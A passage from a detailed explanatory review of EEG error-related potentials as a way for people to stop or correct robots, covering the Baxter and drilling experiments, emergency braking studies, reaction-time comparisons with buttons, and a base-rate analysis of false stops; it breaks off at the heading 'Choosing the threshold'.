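With a robot, unlike a cursor or speller, the person usually watches and gives no command, and a robot arm can't always undo what it has done. There were reasons to expect ErrPs to carry over to robots. When Iturrate and colleagues had six people monitor a cursor, a simulated robot and a real one, the responses differed in timing but not in size or overall shape. Chavarriaga and colleagues also report that decoders kept their accuracy several months after calibration.

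In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues made the ErrP the only channel from the person to the robot. The person sat half a metre from Baxter, an industrial robot made by Rethink Robotics, and looked at a point between two lights, one for each of two objects. One light came on to show which object was correct. The computer then picked an object at random, and Baxter's arm moved sideways towards it. This first movement showed the person which object the robot was heading for and released a switch under the arm, which gave the EEG system the exact time to start recording.

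The system collected 800 ms of EEG from 48 electrodes and decided 10 to 30 ms later whether the recording contained an ErrP. If it found none, the arm reached forward to the object it had already moved towards. If it found one, the arm switched to the other object, and the robot's screen changed from a neutral face to an embarrassed one.

Twelve people took part, only one of whom had used EEG before. Seven only watched the robot, providing recordings for designing the decoder. The other five controlled the robot live. The researchers excluded one of the five because he had been in a meditative state, so the live results come from four people.

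In the live sessions, the computer chose the correct object 70% of the time. When people only watched, it chose correctly 50% of the time in seven of eight sessions. The difference matters because ErrPs are smaller when errors are common. In experiments reviewed by Chavarriaga and colleagues, the response still appeared when 40% or 50% of the actions were errors, but with a lower amplitude.

Each live session had four nine-minute blocks of 50 trials. The first block was only for training the decoder and contained about 15 wrong choices to learn from. During this block the computer told Baxter at random whether to switch, so that participants would also see the robot appear to misread them. The decoder controlled the robot from the second block on, and the researchers retrained it after every block with the data collected so far.

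They deliberately set the decoder's threshold to favour catching errors, on the grounds that a missed error "could break a process or injure a person". It minimised the cost

√(0.7 (1 − TPR)² + 0.3 (1 − TNR)²)

which penalises a missed error more heavily than a false detection.

There are four possible outcomes, depending on the robot's first move and the decoder's output. The last column of the table gives rough counts for 100 trials, assuming the decoder is right 64% of the time, whether the robot's choice was correct or wrong.

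| First move towards | Decoder finds an ErrP? | What the arm does | Final object | Per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object | No | Carries on | Correct | 45 |
| Correct object | Yes (false detection) | Switches | Wrong | 25 |
| Wrong object | Yes | Switches | Correct | 19 |
| Wrong object | No (missed error) | Carries on | Wrong | 11 |

The 64% comes from the offline analysis, in which Salazar-Gomez and colleagues trained and tested the decoder on all of each person's trials, about 190 on average. Accuracy was 64.2%, against a chance level of 56.5% estimated by shuffling the labels, and the AUC was 0.65. They give the live result only as an AUC, which was lower, as they expected, because a live decoder can learn only from earlier blocks.

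With two objects, the arm ends at the correct one exactly when the decoder is right, so a decoder accuracy of 64.2% means the arm would pick the correct object 64.2% of the time. Without the EEG feedback, it would have done so 70% of the time. The decoder carried information about errors, but acting on it would have reversed about 25 correct choices in every 100 trials to fix 19 wrong ones. A higher threshold would have reversed fewer correct choices but missed more errors. So the experiment showed that an ErrP can redirect a robotic arm before it finishes reaching, but the feedback probably made the robot less accurate.

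### A second reaction when the robot gets it wrong

The more promising result was a secondary ErrP, which appeared in participants' EEG after the decoder was wrong and they saw the arm switch away from the correct object or carry on towards the wrong one. Its average amplitude was about twice that of the first response, and its shape varied less from person to person. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues attribute this to engagement, since participants knew the robot was supposed to obey them.

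Offline, a decoder detected secondary ErrPs with 74.0% accuracy overall, against a chance level of 58.2%. Accuracy was 86.5% after a correct first choice (chance 58.4%) and 83.5% after a wrong one, where chance was already 73.2%. The researchers did not test this correction live, but if the arm had also acted on the secondary ErrP, it would have ended at the correct object about 74% of the time, slightly more than the 70% it reached with no correction.

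Some of the 86.5% may not come from recognising an error. After a false detection, the arm changed direction and the face on the screen changed, but neither happened when the decoder left a correct choice alone. A decoder comparing these two kinds of trial could be responding partly to the sudden visual change. The timing was also less certain because the researchers had no switch to mark the start of the arm's second movement and estimated it from earlier trials.

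Aniana Cruz also used a second ErrP live, outside robotics, in a doctoral thesis on brain-computer interfaces. Cruz used it to check automatic corrections, so that users could confirm or change what the computer had decided. Accuracy and the rate of information transfer increased significantly in both offline and live tests.

*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, a study in which robots learned from ErrPs, points out that when ErrPs alone guide a robot, successive ErrPs can correct an action only if there are two options.

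### Halting the robot and letting the hand choose

The same laboratory's next system used a second signal, muscle activity, to choose between three options. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018), Baxter carried a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. Seven people supervised it, one at a time. Each wore an EEG cap and electrodes on the right forearm that recorded the muscles' electrical activity (electromyography, or EMG).

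A light showed the correct target, and the robot began moving its arm toward a target, with a 70% chance of choosing correctly. If the decoder found an ErrP between 200 and 800 ms after the arm began to move, the robot stopped and lit up the target it had chosen. The person then flicked their right hand left or right to step through the targets, and the robot took the selection as final 3.5 seconds after the last gesture. If the decoder found no ErrP, the robot carried on, but the person could still stop it at any time with a gesture, which also moved the selection by one target.

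The robot's first choice was correct in 69.5% of the trials. After the EEG and the gestures had both had their say, the final target was correct in 97.3%. That second figure looks like strong evidence for an ErrP veto until it is set beside the decoder's own accuracy, which Achanccaray and colleagues put at around 54%. (They describe the decoder as tested on two people, but all seven participants used it.)

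DelPreto and colleagues note that the EEG decoder recognised errors about as well as correct choices, so it's reasonable to use 54% for both. In 100 trials, the robot would start towards the wrong target about 30 times. The decoder would halt it in 16 or 17 of these and miss the other 14. Since fewer than 3 trials in 100 ended at the wrong target, people must have corrected at least 11 of the 14 missed errors by gesture, with no help from the EEG. Even when the EEG did halt the robot on the way to a wrong target, the person still had to pick the correct one by gesture.

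The decoder would have halted the robot about 32 times on its way to the correct target. Only about a third of all halts would have followed a real error, and the robot was wrong in nearly a third of all trials, so a halt would have given the person almost no information. It would also have done little harm, because the robot would have paused with the correct target still selected. In a task where stopping mid-movement causes problems, the same decoder would have been a nuisance at best.

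The muscle signals were much more reliable. In a separate block where participants made a gesture on cue, the EMG decoder registered exactly one gesture, the correct one, in 92.8% of 345 trials. During the drilling task it recognised 65.8% of left gestures and 85.2% of right ones, and most of the misses came when someone made several gestures in quick succession. A person could repeat a missed gesture. In about five hours of recording, including pauses when people shifted in their seats, the decoder registered only 17 gestures that nobody had made. Over the same sessions, an EEG decoder that was right 54% of the time would have produced roughly 300 false detections.

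DelPreto and colleagues did not run the drilling task with gestures alone, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the EEG added. Gestures could have stopped the robot in every trial, and the 97.3% could have been reached without ErrPs. The EEG also didn't appear to save time. Trials in which the decoder found an ErrP and the person then gestured took an average of 8.2 seconds longer than undisturbed trials, compared with 5.6 seconds longer when the person interrupted with a gesture. This may be partly because an interrupting gesture both stops the robot and starts the selection.

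This was a hard test for the EEG because the researchers trained the decoder on recordings from only three earlier sessions and never adjusted it to the person using it. The decoder did better offline, where each of its two neural networks had an AUC of about 0.7 and combining them improved the result by three percentage points. In live use with new people it performed close to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about offline results in general.

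### Emergencies and real roads

An emergency stop doesn't have to choose a better target, so it avoids the problem that DelPreto and colleagues solved with gestures. Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, give a good reason to trigger one by EEG. A worker sharing an assembly task with a robot has busy hands, and existing safety systems can't anticipate trouble as well as a person can.

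This is the assembly study mentioned earlier, which staged three failures (a dropped part, a crushed part and an unexpected movement). The team recorded 21 people with a mobile EEG headset during ten assembly tasks. For each stretch of EEG, the program compared the signal with short waves of different widths (the continuous wavelet transform) and counted the peaks. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, then used the counts to classify the stretch as an emergency or not.

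Buerkle and colleagues describe the accuracies as high and found very similar EEG patterns in all three kinds of emergency. If that similarity holds up, one detector could detect kinds of failure it wasn't trained on. But a dropped or crushed part is also sudden and probably noisy, so the shared pattern may partly be a startle response. A startle response might work well enough as an alarm, but it would presumably also occur when someone else in the workshop drops a tool.

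Achanccaray and colleagues analyzed their data offline and report that a 250 ms window worked best of those they compared. They also note that experience affects the brain's response to an emergency, and that their participants, unlike the operators who would use such a system, had no experience with robots. A worker who has often seen a robot drop parts may hardly react when it happens again. Buerkle and colleagues propose the EEG stop as an addition to existing safety systems, not a replacement.

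The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from driving. In *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task* (2015), Zhang, Chavarriaga and their co-workers detected ErrPs live while people drove. The experiment is evidence that the signal can be detected in a moving car, despite the vibration and the many other demands on the driver's attention. It didn't test a veto because, as Salazar-Gomez and colleagues point out, the detections had no influence on what the system did.

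Experiments with wearable robots have also measured detection. In *Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, people controlled an upper-body robotic frame by imagining a reach to move it towards a goal or imagining rest to keep it still. When a person failed to sustain the intended mental state, the robot did the wrong thing, and a decoder that had not been trained on that person detected the mismatch with an average AUC of 0.77. These errors came from the person's own failed commands, so they were more like the errors in the early cursor experiments than the mistakes of an autonomous robot.

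### The wider record

A review by Achanccaray and colleagues, published in May 2026, covers 13 studies from the previous nine years. Average accuracy ranges from 54%, in the drilling experiment, to 87.2%, in a study in which a robot learned what a person's gestures meant. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* reports higher figures, with an average of TPR and TNR of 91% for a simulated robot and 92% for a real one. Differences this large probably reflect the tasks and the training data at least as much as the decoders.

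The decoder ran live in eight of the 13 studies and on recordings in the other five. Six of the live studies used the ErrP to teach the robot or adapt its behaviour, and only two used it to correct what the robot was doing at that moment. One of these used DelPreto and colleagues' drilling robot, and the other used a wheelchair in a simulator. The user chose a destination, the wheelchair planned a route, and an ErrP made it plan a new one. In an earlier offline test, detection accuracy was 78.6% for errors that arose as the wheelchair approached obstacles. In the live version, users completed the task better with the ErrP than with another brain signal, the response to a steadily flickering light, and they needed to engage less.

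The review leaves out the 2017 Baxter experiment and the work of Lopes-Dias and colleagues, in which a detected ErrP returned control of a halted robotic arm to the person steering it. Even with both included, there are only a handful of experiments in which an ErrP changed what a robot was doing at the time.

In most of the 13 studies the researchers staged the errors, and in the others errors arose as a robot learned or interacted with its surroundings. Achanccaray and colleagues consider natural errors closer to real use, although staged errors are easier to produce. The staged error rates of 20% to 35% were also higher than a working robot's would be, which made a larger share of the decoders' detections correct. At an error rate of 30%, about a third of the drilling robot's halts were correct, even though its decoder was weak. At an error rate of 1%, about 99 of every 100 halts would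 have been false.

Two of the studies examined how the watcher's mental state affects the ErrP. In one, people moved a robotic arm in a game while doing mental arithmetic of varying difficulty, and the arm stopped unexpectedly in 33% of the trials. Hard arithmetic made the ErrP smaller. In the other, an autonomous robot explored a large virtual maze, asked the person which way to go at each junction, and then took a different direction in 30% of the trials. Some participants were bored by the second half, and their ErrPs shrank. Both results matter for a real veto, because a supervisor is likely to be bored after watching a reliable machine for hours, or overloaded when watching several machines.

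Oklahoma State University's *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026) describes the newest project, led by mechanical engineer Hemanth Manjunatha, on robots that people control remotely in places such as nuclear sites and the deep sea. When the system detects an ErrP, the robot can slow down, stop or hand control back to the operator. The decoder first learns general patterns from many recordings and then adapts to each new user, which should shorten calibration.

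The project also limits the robot's behaviour with formal rules written in Signal Temporal Logic, a mathematical language for describing how quantities may change over time. A rule might require that the arm never exceed a certain speed within a metre of a person, or that it stop within half a second of a detected error. Software can check a planned movement against such rules. If the robot obeys them, the speed limit holds even when the EEG decoder fails, but the stopping rule has no effect if the decoder misses the error.

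Oklahoma State University says the team tests its methods on thousands of simulated robot interactions and will release its data, models and code. The March 2026 announcement doesn't give the number of participants, detection rates or the number of false stops, so the project has so far made public only a design.

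## Is it faster than pressing a button?

A person whose finger already rests on a stop button will probably react faster than an ErrP decoder. Decoders have typically needed the EEG from the first 0.5 to 0.8 seconds after an error became visible. In a driving simulator, people who saw an obstacle in front of a self-driving car stopped the car with a mouse click after 0.37 seconds on average. The decoder is more likely to be faster if the person's hands are full or paralysed, or if the button is out of reach.

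These times come from separate experiments, since none of the ErrP studies in the previous sections timed a decoder against a button press in the same task. In *Human in the collaborative loop*, a review of robots that work alongside people, Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain's response to a mistake is a much faster signal than a button press, but they don't report a direct comparison either. For now, the only way to compare the two routes is to add up the delays in each.

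### The delays in each route

Suppose the error takes a time *v* to become visible. With an ErrP veto, the system then records EEG until the decoder's window ends, *w* milliseconds later, and spends a time *c* on computation. The machine takes a further time *m* to respond. A person with a button faces the same *v* and *m*, with a reaction time *r* in between, which covers seeing the error, deciding to act and moving the finger. So

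ErrP veto = *v* + *w* + *c* + *m*

button = *v* + *r* + *m*

and the ErrP is faster only if *w* + *c* is smaller than *r*.

The delays that affect both the decoder and the button can be long. In the robot-arm experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, the arm began its upward movement 210 ms after the computer logged the error, and neither a decoder nor a finger could have reacted before then. When a robot reaches for one of two objects, nobody can tell that it is the wrong one until the arm starts to veer to one side.

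In the first Baxter experiment, *w* was 800 ms and *c* was 10 to 30 ms, so the system decided 810 to 830 ms after the arm first moved. Anyone who could press a button within 0.8 seconds would have been faster. Lopes-Dias and colleagues trained their decoder on windows that ended 750 ms after the arm began to rise, and they required detections in two consecutive windows, 18 ms apart. If the decoder needs the whole response, it decides after about 750 to 770 ms. It can decide earlier, because a window that contains most of the response may score high enough, but it can also decide later. In the live test, most detections came within a second.

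These times are much longer than 250 ms, when the best-known peak of a watcher's ErrP occurs. That peak is measured in the average of many recordings, and a decoder that has only one recording needs more of the wave. The early part of the wave is also the weakest when a machine makes the error. When an algorithm erred in the experiment by de Visser and colleagues, the early dip was only about half as large as the positive wave that followed. If single events vary by 8.3 µV, as in the example in the first section, guesses based on the dip alone would be right about 55% of the time, and guesses based on the later wave alone about 60%. A real decoder does better by combining electrodes and moments, but one that used only the first 250 ms would still miss the stronger, later part of the signal. Filtering the signal live delays the peaks further.

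Pilacinski and colleagues estimate that a system can detect a complete ErrP about 500 ms after the error. In Spüler and Niethammer's video-game study, the best window for continuous detection also ended at 500 ms, but the best window ended at 900 ms when the starting time was known. Achanccaray and colleagues found that 250 ms windows worked best for staged emergencies with an industrial arm. However, detection speed depends on when the window ends, and a 250 ms window that starts 300 ms after the event still ends at 550 ms.

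The review argues that the brain is faster by using a different figure, less than 100 ms for the brain to recognise a mistake. That figure describes people's brain responses to their own slips, which come earlier than responses to a machine's errors, and it doesn't include the time a decoder needs.

Pilacinski and colleagues also count the time the system takes to check that the signal really is an error response, which the formula leaves out. They favour double-checking because single-trial detection is 65% to 95% accurate, depending on the task and the person. One way to double-check is to wait for a secondary ErrP, which people produce only after seeing the machine's response to the first. If Baxter had needed another 800 ms of EEG for this, the final decision would have come more than 1.6 seconds after the arm first moved.

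### How fast people react

Reaction time depends on the task. Zou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human*, measured two kinds of reaction in 20 able-bodied adults with an average age of 50. In the simple task, people clicked a mouse as soon as they saw a white circle appear on a black screen, which took them 165 ms on average. This is very fast, partly because the researchers accepted any click at least 50 ms after the circle appeared, which probably let in some lucky guesses.

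The other task was close to a real veto. A simulated car drove itself through a town at 5 miles per hour, in changing light and shadow, and an obstacle sometimes appeared 20 m ahead. People had one second to stop the car with a click, but had to leave the mouse alone when the road was clear. The average reaction time rose to 370 ms.

Emergency braking with a foot takes about twice as long. In a Berlin simulator study, people took 660 ms on average to press the brake after the car in front began to brake. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention During Simulated Driving*, measured an average of 762 ms in a similar task with 11 people. The fastest response took 300 ms and the slowest 1,490 ms, and nine out of ten fell between 520 and 1,020 ms. A safety system would have to allow for the slow responses.

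| Event | Response | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| A circle appears on a blank screen | Mouse click | 165 ms |
| An obstacle appears on a simulated road | Mouse click | 370 ms |
| The car in front brakes | Foot on brake pedal | 660 ms and 762 ms |
| A game cursor goes the wrong way | ErrP, continuous detection | 500 ms |
| A robotic arm halts and rises | ErrP, continuous detection | 750 to 770 ms |
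| A robot moves towards the wrong object | ErrP, known starting time | 810 to 830 ms |

The first three rows give average reaction times, and the ErrP rows show when the decoder has all the EEG it was trained to use. Most people who click in time succeed, but the ErrP decoders in the table missed many errors.

The tasks also differ too much for a strict ranking. A person in a reaction-time experiment expects something to happen every few seconds and knows exactly what to do. Someone who has watched a reliable robot for an hour would react more slowly, and might need a moment to work out whether an odd movement is a mistake. Their ErrP would probably be smaller and later too, but nobody has measured whether the ErrP or the button press is affected more.

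Pilacinski and colleagues say that the usual speed limit for a robot sharing a workspace with a person is 250 mm per second. At that speed, the arm moves about 9 cm in the 370 ms a person takes to click, and about 20 cm before a Baxter-style decoder reaches a decision. In both cases, the arm travels farther while braking.

Two experiments came close to a direct comparison. In the drilling task by DelPreto and colleagues, stopping the robot with a gesture took less time than stopping it with EEG, but those times included choosing the right target afterwards. In the maze experiment by Liu and colleagues, people pressed a button at every error, but the researchers aligned the EEG to the press, so the decoder's timing started only once the hand had responded.

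A fair comparison would have the same people respond to the same errors with both the button and the decoder, timed from when the error became visible. It would also have to hold the rate of false stops equal, because a decoder with a lower threshold and a person willing to guess both respond sooner. Some blocks would need to omit the button, because preparing to press it produces brain activity that a decoder could use.

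### Detecting braking before the foot moves

EEG has been faster than a limb in research on driving, though the signal wasn't an ErrP. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (2011), Stefan Haufe and his co-workers in Berlin tested whether a computer could detect that a driver was about to brake hard before the driver's foot moved the pedal. Some cars already brake by themselves once their sensors indicate a likely crash and the driver touches the brake. Detecting the driver's intention earlier would let such a system start sooner.

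Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed a computer-controlled car at 100 km/h, 20 m behind it. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked sharply and its brake lights flashed, and the participants had to brake at once to avoid a crash. They drove for three blocks of 45 minutes. TU Berlin's description of the data lists 59 EEG electrodes and muscle sensors (EMG) at the right shin and knee. The researchers defined response time by the first measurable movement of the brake pedal.

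*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same group, describes three overlapping brain signals that preceded the braking. A dip in voltage at the back and sides of the head came from the visual system's response to the flashing lights. A positive wave further forward was a P300, the wave that spellers use. A slow negative shift over the middle of the head, the readiness potential, reflected preparation to move the foot. The researchers suspect that each signal occurs often in normal driving and that the combination distinguishes emergency braking.

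The researchers then trained a classifier to separate emergency braking from ordinary driving and tested it at successive moments up to 1.2 seconds after the brake lights flashed. At each moment it used the previous 1.5 seconds of data. Between about 200 and 1,000 ms after the flash, it was significantly more accurate with EEG and EMG than with the pedals alone. EEG reached a given level of accuracy first, followed by EMG and then the pedals.

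The team simulated an assistance system to measure the time saved. A version that used EEG and EMG detected emergency braking 130 ms earlier than one that relied on the pedal. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3.6 m in that time. Benjamin Blankertz, one of the researchers, gave the average response time as 660 ms in Scientific American's *Fast Brake*, so the saving was about a fifth. If the pedal-based system responded as soon as the pedal moved, the EEG and EMG system detected braking at about 530 ms, no earlier than the 500 ms that Pilacinski and colleagues give for an ErrP. It was faster than the driver's foot because the foot is slow, but it would have been slower than a finger that clicked after 370 ms.

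The 130 ms saving also comes from EEG and EMG combined, and the published summary doesn't give a separate figure for EEG alone. An EMG sensor on the leg already shows that a movement has begun, and it is easier to wear than an EEG cap.

The system detected that a driver who had seen the danger was preparing to brake. For a veto, anticipating a deliberate act matters more than the number of milliseconds saved. An ErrP decoder would respond to a person's reaction to a mistake whether or not they meant to do anything about it. The braking method could still help someone supervising a robot. If they decide to press a stop button, a decoder might detect the preparation and stop the robot before their finger reaches it. That stop would be based on something closer to a decision than an ErrP is.

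However, a driver may prepare to brake and then decide that it's safer to swerve or to lift off the accelerator and slow down gently. Blankertz told Scientific American that "we cannot decide from the brain signal where is the point of no return". A system that braked at the first sign of preparation would sometimes override the driver's better judgment, and could cause a crash. The Berlin group's review also mentions using the extra time only to tighten the seat belts, which would lessen the impact of a crash and do little harm if the detection were false.

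### On a real road

Three years later the group repeated the experiment with 20 people driving a real car on a closed test track (Haufe, Kim and colleagues, 2014, *Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving*). The brain signals looked like those in the simulator, and adding EEG and EMG improved detection by a similar amount. The results also held when drivers did a listening task that imitated a passenger talking to them.

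This is reassuring because a moving car shakes the electrodes and gives the driver much more to look at. It doesn't show how often the system would brake by mistake on an ordinary journey, because on the test track, as in the simulator, the car in front repeatedly braked suddenly and the drivers knew it would. The 130 ms saving came from the simulator, and the group's own review calls the detector behind that estimate "simplistic".

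### What an earlier decision costs

A decoder can decide sooner if its EEG window ends sooner, but it then has less signal to use. Liang and colleagues measured this tradeoff for braking. Their participants drove at 90 km/h behind another car and braked hard whenever its brake lights came on. In separate sessions, the car in front kept a steady speed and participants braked when they chose. The researchers took one second of EEG, ending either when the foot pressed the pedal or earlier, and used a classifier to predict whether the person was about to brake. Braking and non-braking samples were equally common, so chance was 50%.

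With a window that ended at the pedal press, the best method was right 95.0% of the time. It compared how the electrodes varied together in each sample with a typical pattern for each condition. When the window ended 100 ms earlier, its accuracy fell to 86.4%. A car at 90 km/h travels 2.5 m in those 100 ms. An older method, which applied linear discriminant analysis to combinations of electrodes, was less accurate at the pedal press (88.9%), but its accuracy fell much less with earlier windows, to 87.0% at 100 ms before the press and about 83% at 200 ms before.

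The researchers trained each classifier on the last second before the press, then tested it on one-second windows that ended earlier, without retraining it. Some of the loss may come from this mismatch, and training on earlier windows might recover part of it. On the other hand, the non-braking samples came from at least three seconds away from any braking, so they included none of the harder cases, such as a driver who moves a foot towards the pedal and then changes their mind.

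People's own unprompted braking was much harder to detect. The best method separated it from normal driving only 65% of the time at the pedal press, and 62% of the time 100 ms earlier. The average EEG showed a small shift starting about 900 ms before the foot moved, but it was barely visible in single recordings. Pilacinski and colleagues suggest that a brain-machine interface could predict a worker's movement up to half a second ahead, so that a robot could stop before a collision. That seems optimistic for EEG given the braking results, at least when the movement isn't a response to something sudden. The EEG of a supervisor who calmly decides to stop a robot might be as hard to decode as these drivers' EEG was.

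The brain's response to brake lights also begins at a predictable time, because the lights flash and everyone sees them at the same moment. Most robot errors, such as picking up the wrong screw, come with no such signal.

### Clicking with an implant

Electrodes inside the skull record a much clearer signal than EEG, and a decoder using that signal can match an able-bodied person's reaction time. The 20 adults in the clicking tasks described earlier were a comparison group for a 50-year-old man with arms and legs paralysed by a spinal cord injury. He had two sets of 96 electrodes in his brain, one in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and one in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan movements. He tried to bend a finger, and a decoder turned the attempt into a mouse click. This was a deliberate command and did not involve an ErrP.

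In the circle task he took 137 ms on average, compared with 165 ms for the able-bodied group. In the braking task he took 290 ms, compared with 370 ms. By bypassing the nerves and muscles of the arm, the electrodes might save 28 ms in the first task and 80 ms in the second. At 5 miles per hour, the simulated car travels about 18 cm in 80 ms.

He was faster in the circle task but made more false clicks. His true negative rate was 73.3%, compared with 87.5% for the others, counting clicks that came too early or too late as false. The able-bodied people showed the same trade-off. The three quickest averaged between 129 and 139 ms and had true negative rates between 65% and 75%, while a slower one, at 182 ms, made no false clicks. He may just have been one of the people who click fast and carelessly in a dull task. The braking task is better evidence for the implant, because he was faster than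 18 of the 20 without a significant loss of accuracy.

One person's results can't settle the matter, though. As the researchers point out, he may have had quick reactions before his injury, and he had more practice than the others. They also tested six of his hand movements and kept the two that worked best. The 137 ms was for his right index finger, while the slowest of the six movements took 168 ms, about the same as the able-bodied average. Zou and colleagues did not select the best movements for the other participants in this way.

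The same man later steered a full-sized Ford in Michigan from California. Communication, video and the car's response added delays so long that a few tens of milliseconds no longer mattered. On average, 1,333 ms passed between his command and seeing the car respond on one test course, and 750 ms on another. The researchers limited the car to 4 miles per hour, but it still travelled about 2.4 m during the longer delay. The man slowed or stopped the car with the same cursor he used to steer, and safety drivers on board could take over. The separate brake click worked only in the simulator.

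A remotely operated robot would have the same problem. If video reaches the operator half a second late and the stop command takes as long to return, the two delays add a second to the operator's reaction time, whether the operator presses a button or the system detects an ErrP. A faster decoder would shorten *w* but not *v* or *m*.

### When the brain signal could win

A veto based on error potentials is most plausibly faster than a button when the worker's hands are busy. Pilacinski and colleagues note that buttons, keyboards and mice interrupt assembly work because the worker has to take a hand away from the task. A worker who is holding a part has to put it down, find the button and press it. They don't say how long this takes. If a click takes 370 ms with the finger in place, then by the times in the table, a decoder that decides after 500 ms is faster if putting the part down and reaching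 for the button add more than 130 ms, and one that decides after 820 ms is faster only if they add more than 450 ms.

The EEG would also have to beat other ways to stop a robot when a person's hands are full, such as a foot pedal, a spoken command or the muscle sensors that DelPreto and colleagues used. Pilacinski and colleagues suggest combining EEG with pupil measurements, which they say can be faster. But the study they cite for this measured how quickly pupils respond to light, and pupils may respond more slowly to an error.

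Someone who can't move their hands can't press a button, so even a slow ErrP would be better for them than calling for a carer. But four of the eight people with spinal cord injuries who tried the Graz robot arm showed no clear ErrP, so the signal wouldn't work for everyone who needs it. A click made through a brain implant is far quicker than any ErrP decoder in the table, though it requires brain surgery.

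An operator may also be slow to press a button for reasons unrelated to movement. They might see at once that a robot has done something wrong but hesitate to stop it, because stopping would ruin the batch or because a colleague may have changed the plan. The ErrP would come before the hesitation and could arrive seconds before the button press. But a veto triggered by the ErrP would also stop the robot before the operator had weighed those reasons, which may matter more than the time saved.

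EEG can save time only between the moment a person notices an error and the moment they act on it. An operator who needs three seconds to notice that a weld is in the wrong place produces no ErrP during those three seconds, so the EEG veto and the button press are both delayed.

Another way to gain time is to show people what the robot is about to do. Pilacinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot communicated its intention before each movement and the operator judged it in advance. A decoder detected the resulting ErrPs with 77.57% accuracy before the robot had done anything wrong. With a second's warning, an 820 ms decision would come in time, but so would almost any button press. The robot would also have to wait before every action, including the correct ones.

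## How many false stops and missed errors would it produce?

Nearly every stop would be false for a machine that rarely makes mistakes. Lopes-Dias and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8% in their live test with a robotic arm. If one action in a hundred were an error, a veto with those rates would be right about once in 20 stops and would miss 30% of the errors.

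### From the two rates to precision

The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the decoder detects an error when one occurs. An operator whose robot has just stopped needs to know the precision, which is the share of the decoder's stops that follow real errors. Precision depends on the base rate of errors as well as on the decoder.

Let *b* again be the base rate. Out of all actions, the decoder correctly flags a share *b* × TPR and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)(1 − TNR). Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, which is a case of Bayes' rule:

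precision = *b* × TPR / [*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*)(1 − TNR)]

At the robot-arm experiment's 30% error rate, 69% of stops would catch real errors (0.21 / (0.21 + 0.092)). The table shows results for the same decoder on 10,000 actions by machines that err less often.

| Base rate | Errors | Caught | Missed | False stops | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 924 | 69% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 1,188 | 37% |
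| 1% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 1,307 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1,319 | 0.5% |

As the machine's error rate falls from 10%, the number of false stops hardly changes, because almost all the actions are already correct. Precision drops sharply because there are fewer errors to catch.

At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 99 to 1 against an error. A detection multiplies the odds of an error by TPR / (1 − TNR). For this decoder that factor is 5.3 at any base rate, so after a detection the odds are still about 19 to 1 against an error. For half of the stops to be right, the factor would have to be 99. With the TPR still at 70%, the TNR would have to rise to 99.3%.

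This is easy to miss in laboratory experiments because their machines err so often. In the two public datasets that Wyman and Hirshfield used, errors made up about 35% and 20% of trials. With the TPR and TNR estimated earlier for their decoder (about 78% each on one dataset and 72% on the other), precision would be 66% and 39%. If only 1% of trials were errors, it would be 3.5% and 2.5%.

Stronger decoders help, mostly because their TNR is higher. Two participants in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* had similar averages of TPR and TNR, 91% and 88%. The first had a TPR of 86% and a TNR of 96%, and the second had 92% and 83%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be 18% for the first and 5% for the second, despite the second's higher TPR. A third participant reached a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 98%, but two out of three stops would still be false.

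Summaries in words can mislead in the same way. *Characterization of error-related potentials*, a study of an exoskeleton that people control by imagining movements, reports that the system would cancel most wrong commands and only a small number of correct ones. That is a good result for an interface that often gets its user's commands wrong, but on a machine that rarely errs, most stops could still be false even if the system stopped only a small share of the correct actions.

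All these figures assume that the TPR and TNR stay the same when errors become rare. *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* offers some support for this. In its three experiments, devices began by moving at random and made fewer errors as they learned from people's ErrPs. The decoder's average accuracy was 72.5% to 74.3% across the experiments, and it didn't change significantly as errors became less frequent. But a device that is still learning errs far more often than one action in a hundred. At lower error rates, the TPR could rise because ErrPs are larger when errors are unexpected, or fall because they are smaller when the person is bored.

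### When the veto is worth having

A precision of 5% doesn't settle whether to use the veto, because a missed error may cost far more than a false stop. Let a false stop cost one unit and a missed error *R* units. With no veto, errors cost *b* × *R* per action on average. The veto removes a share TPR of that cost and adds (1 − *b*)(1 − TNR) in false stops, so it pays for itself if

*R* > (1 − TNR)(1 − *b*) / (TPR × *b*)

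The right-hand side is the number of false stops per caught error. It is 188 at a base rate of 0.1%, about 19 (1,307 / 70) at 1%, and 0.44 at 30%. At the laboratory rate of 30%, the veto would therefore be worth having even if a false stop were twice as bad as a missed error.

If restarting the robot takes ten seconds and 1% of its actions are errors, the veto is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than losing about three minutes of work. A misplaced screw found at the next station might do less harm than that, but an injury would obviously do more.

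The rule favors the veto in three ways. It ignores the interruption caused by a correct stop, and counting it raises the break-even point from 19 to 20. It assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm. If the stop comes late and prevents only half, the break-even point doubles to about 37. It also assumes that nobody else can stop the machine. If the operator would have caught nine out of ten of the same errors by hand in time, the veto adds only a tenth of the benefit, and a missed error would have to be about 187 times as bad as a false stop for the veto to break even.

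### Choosing the threshold

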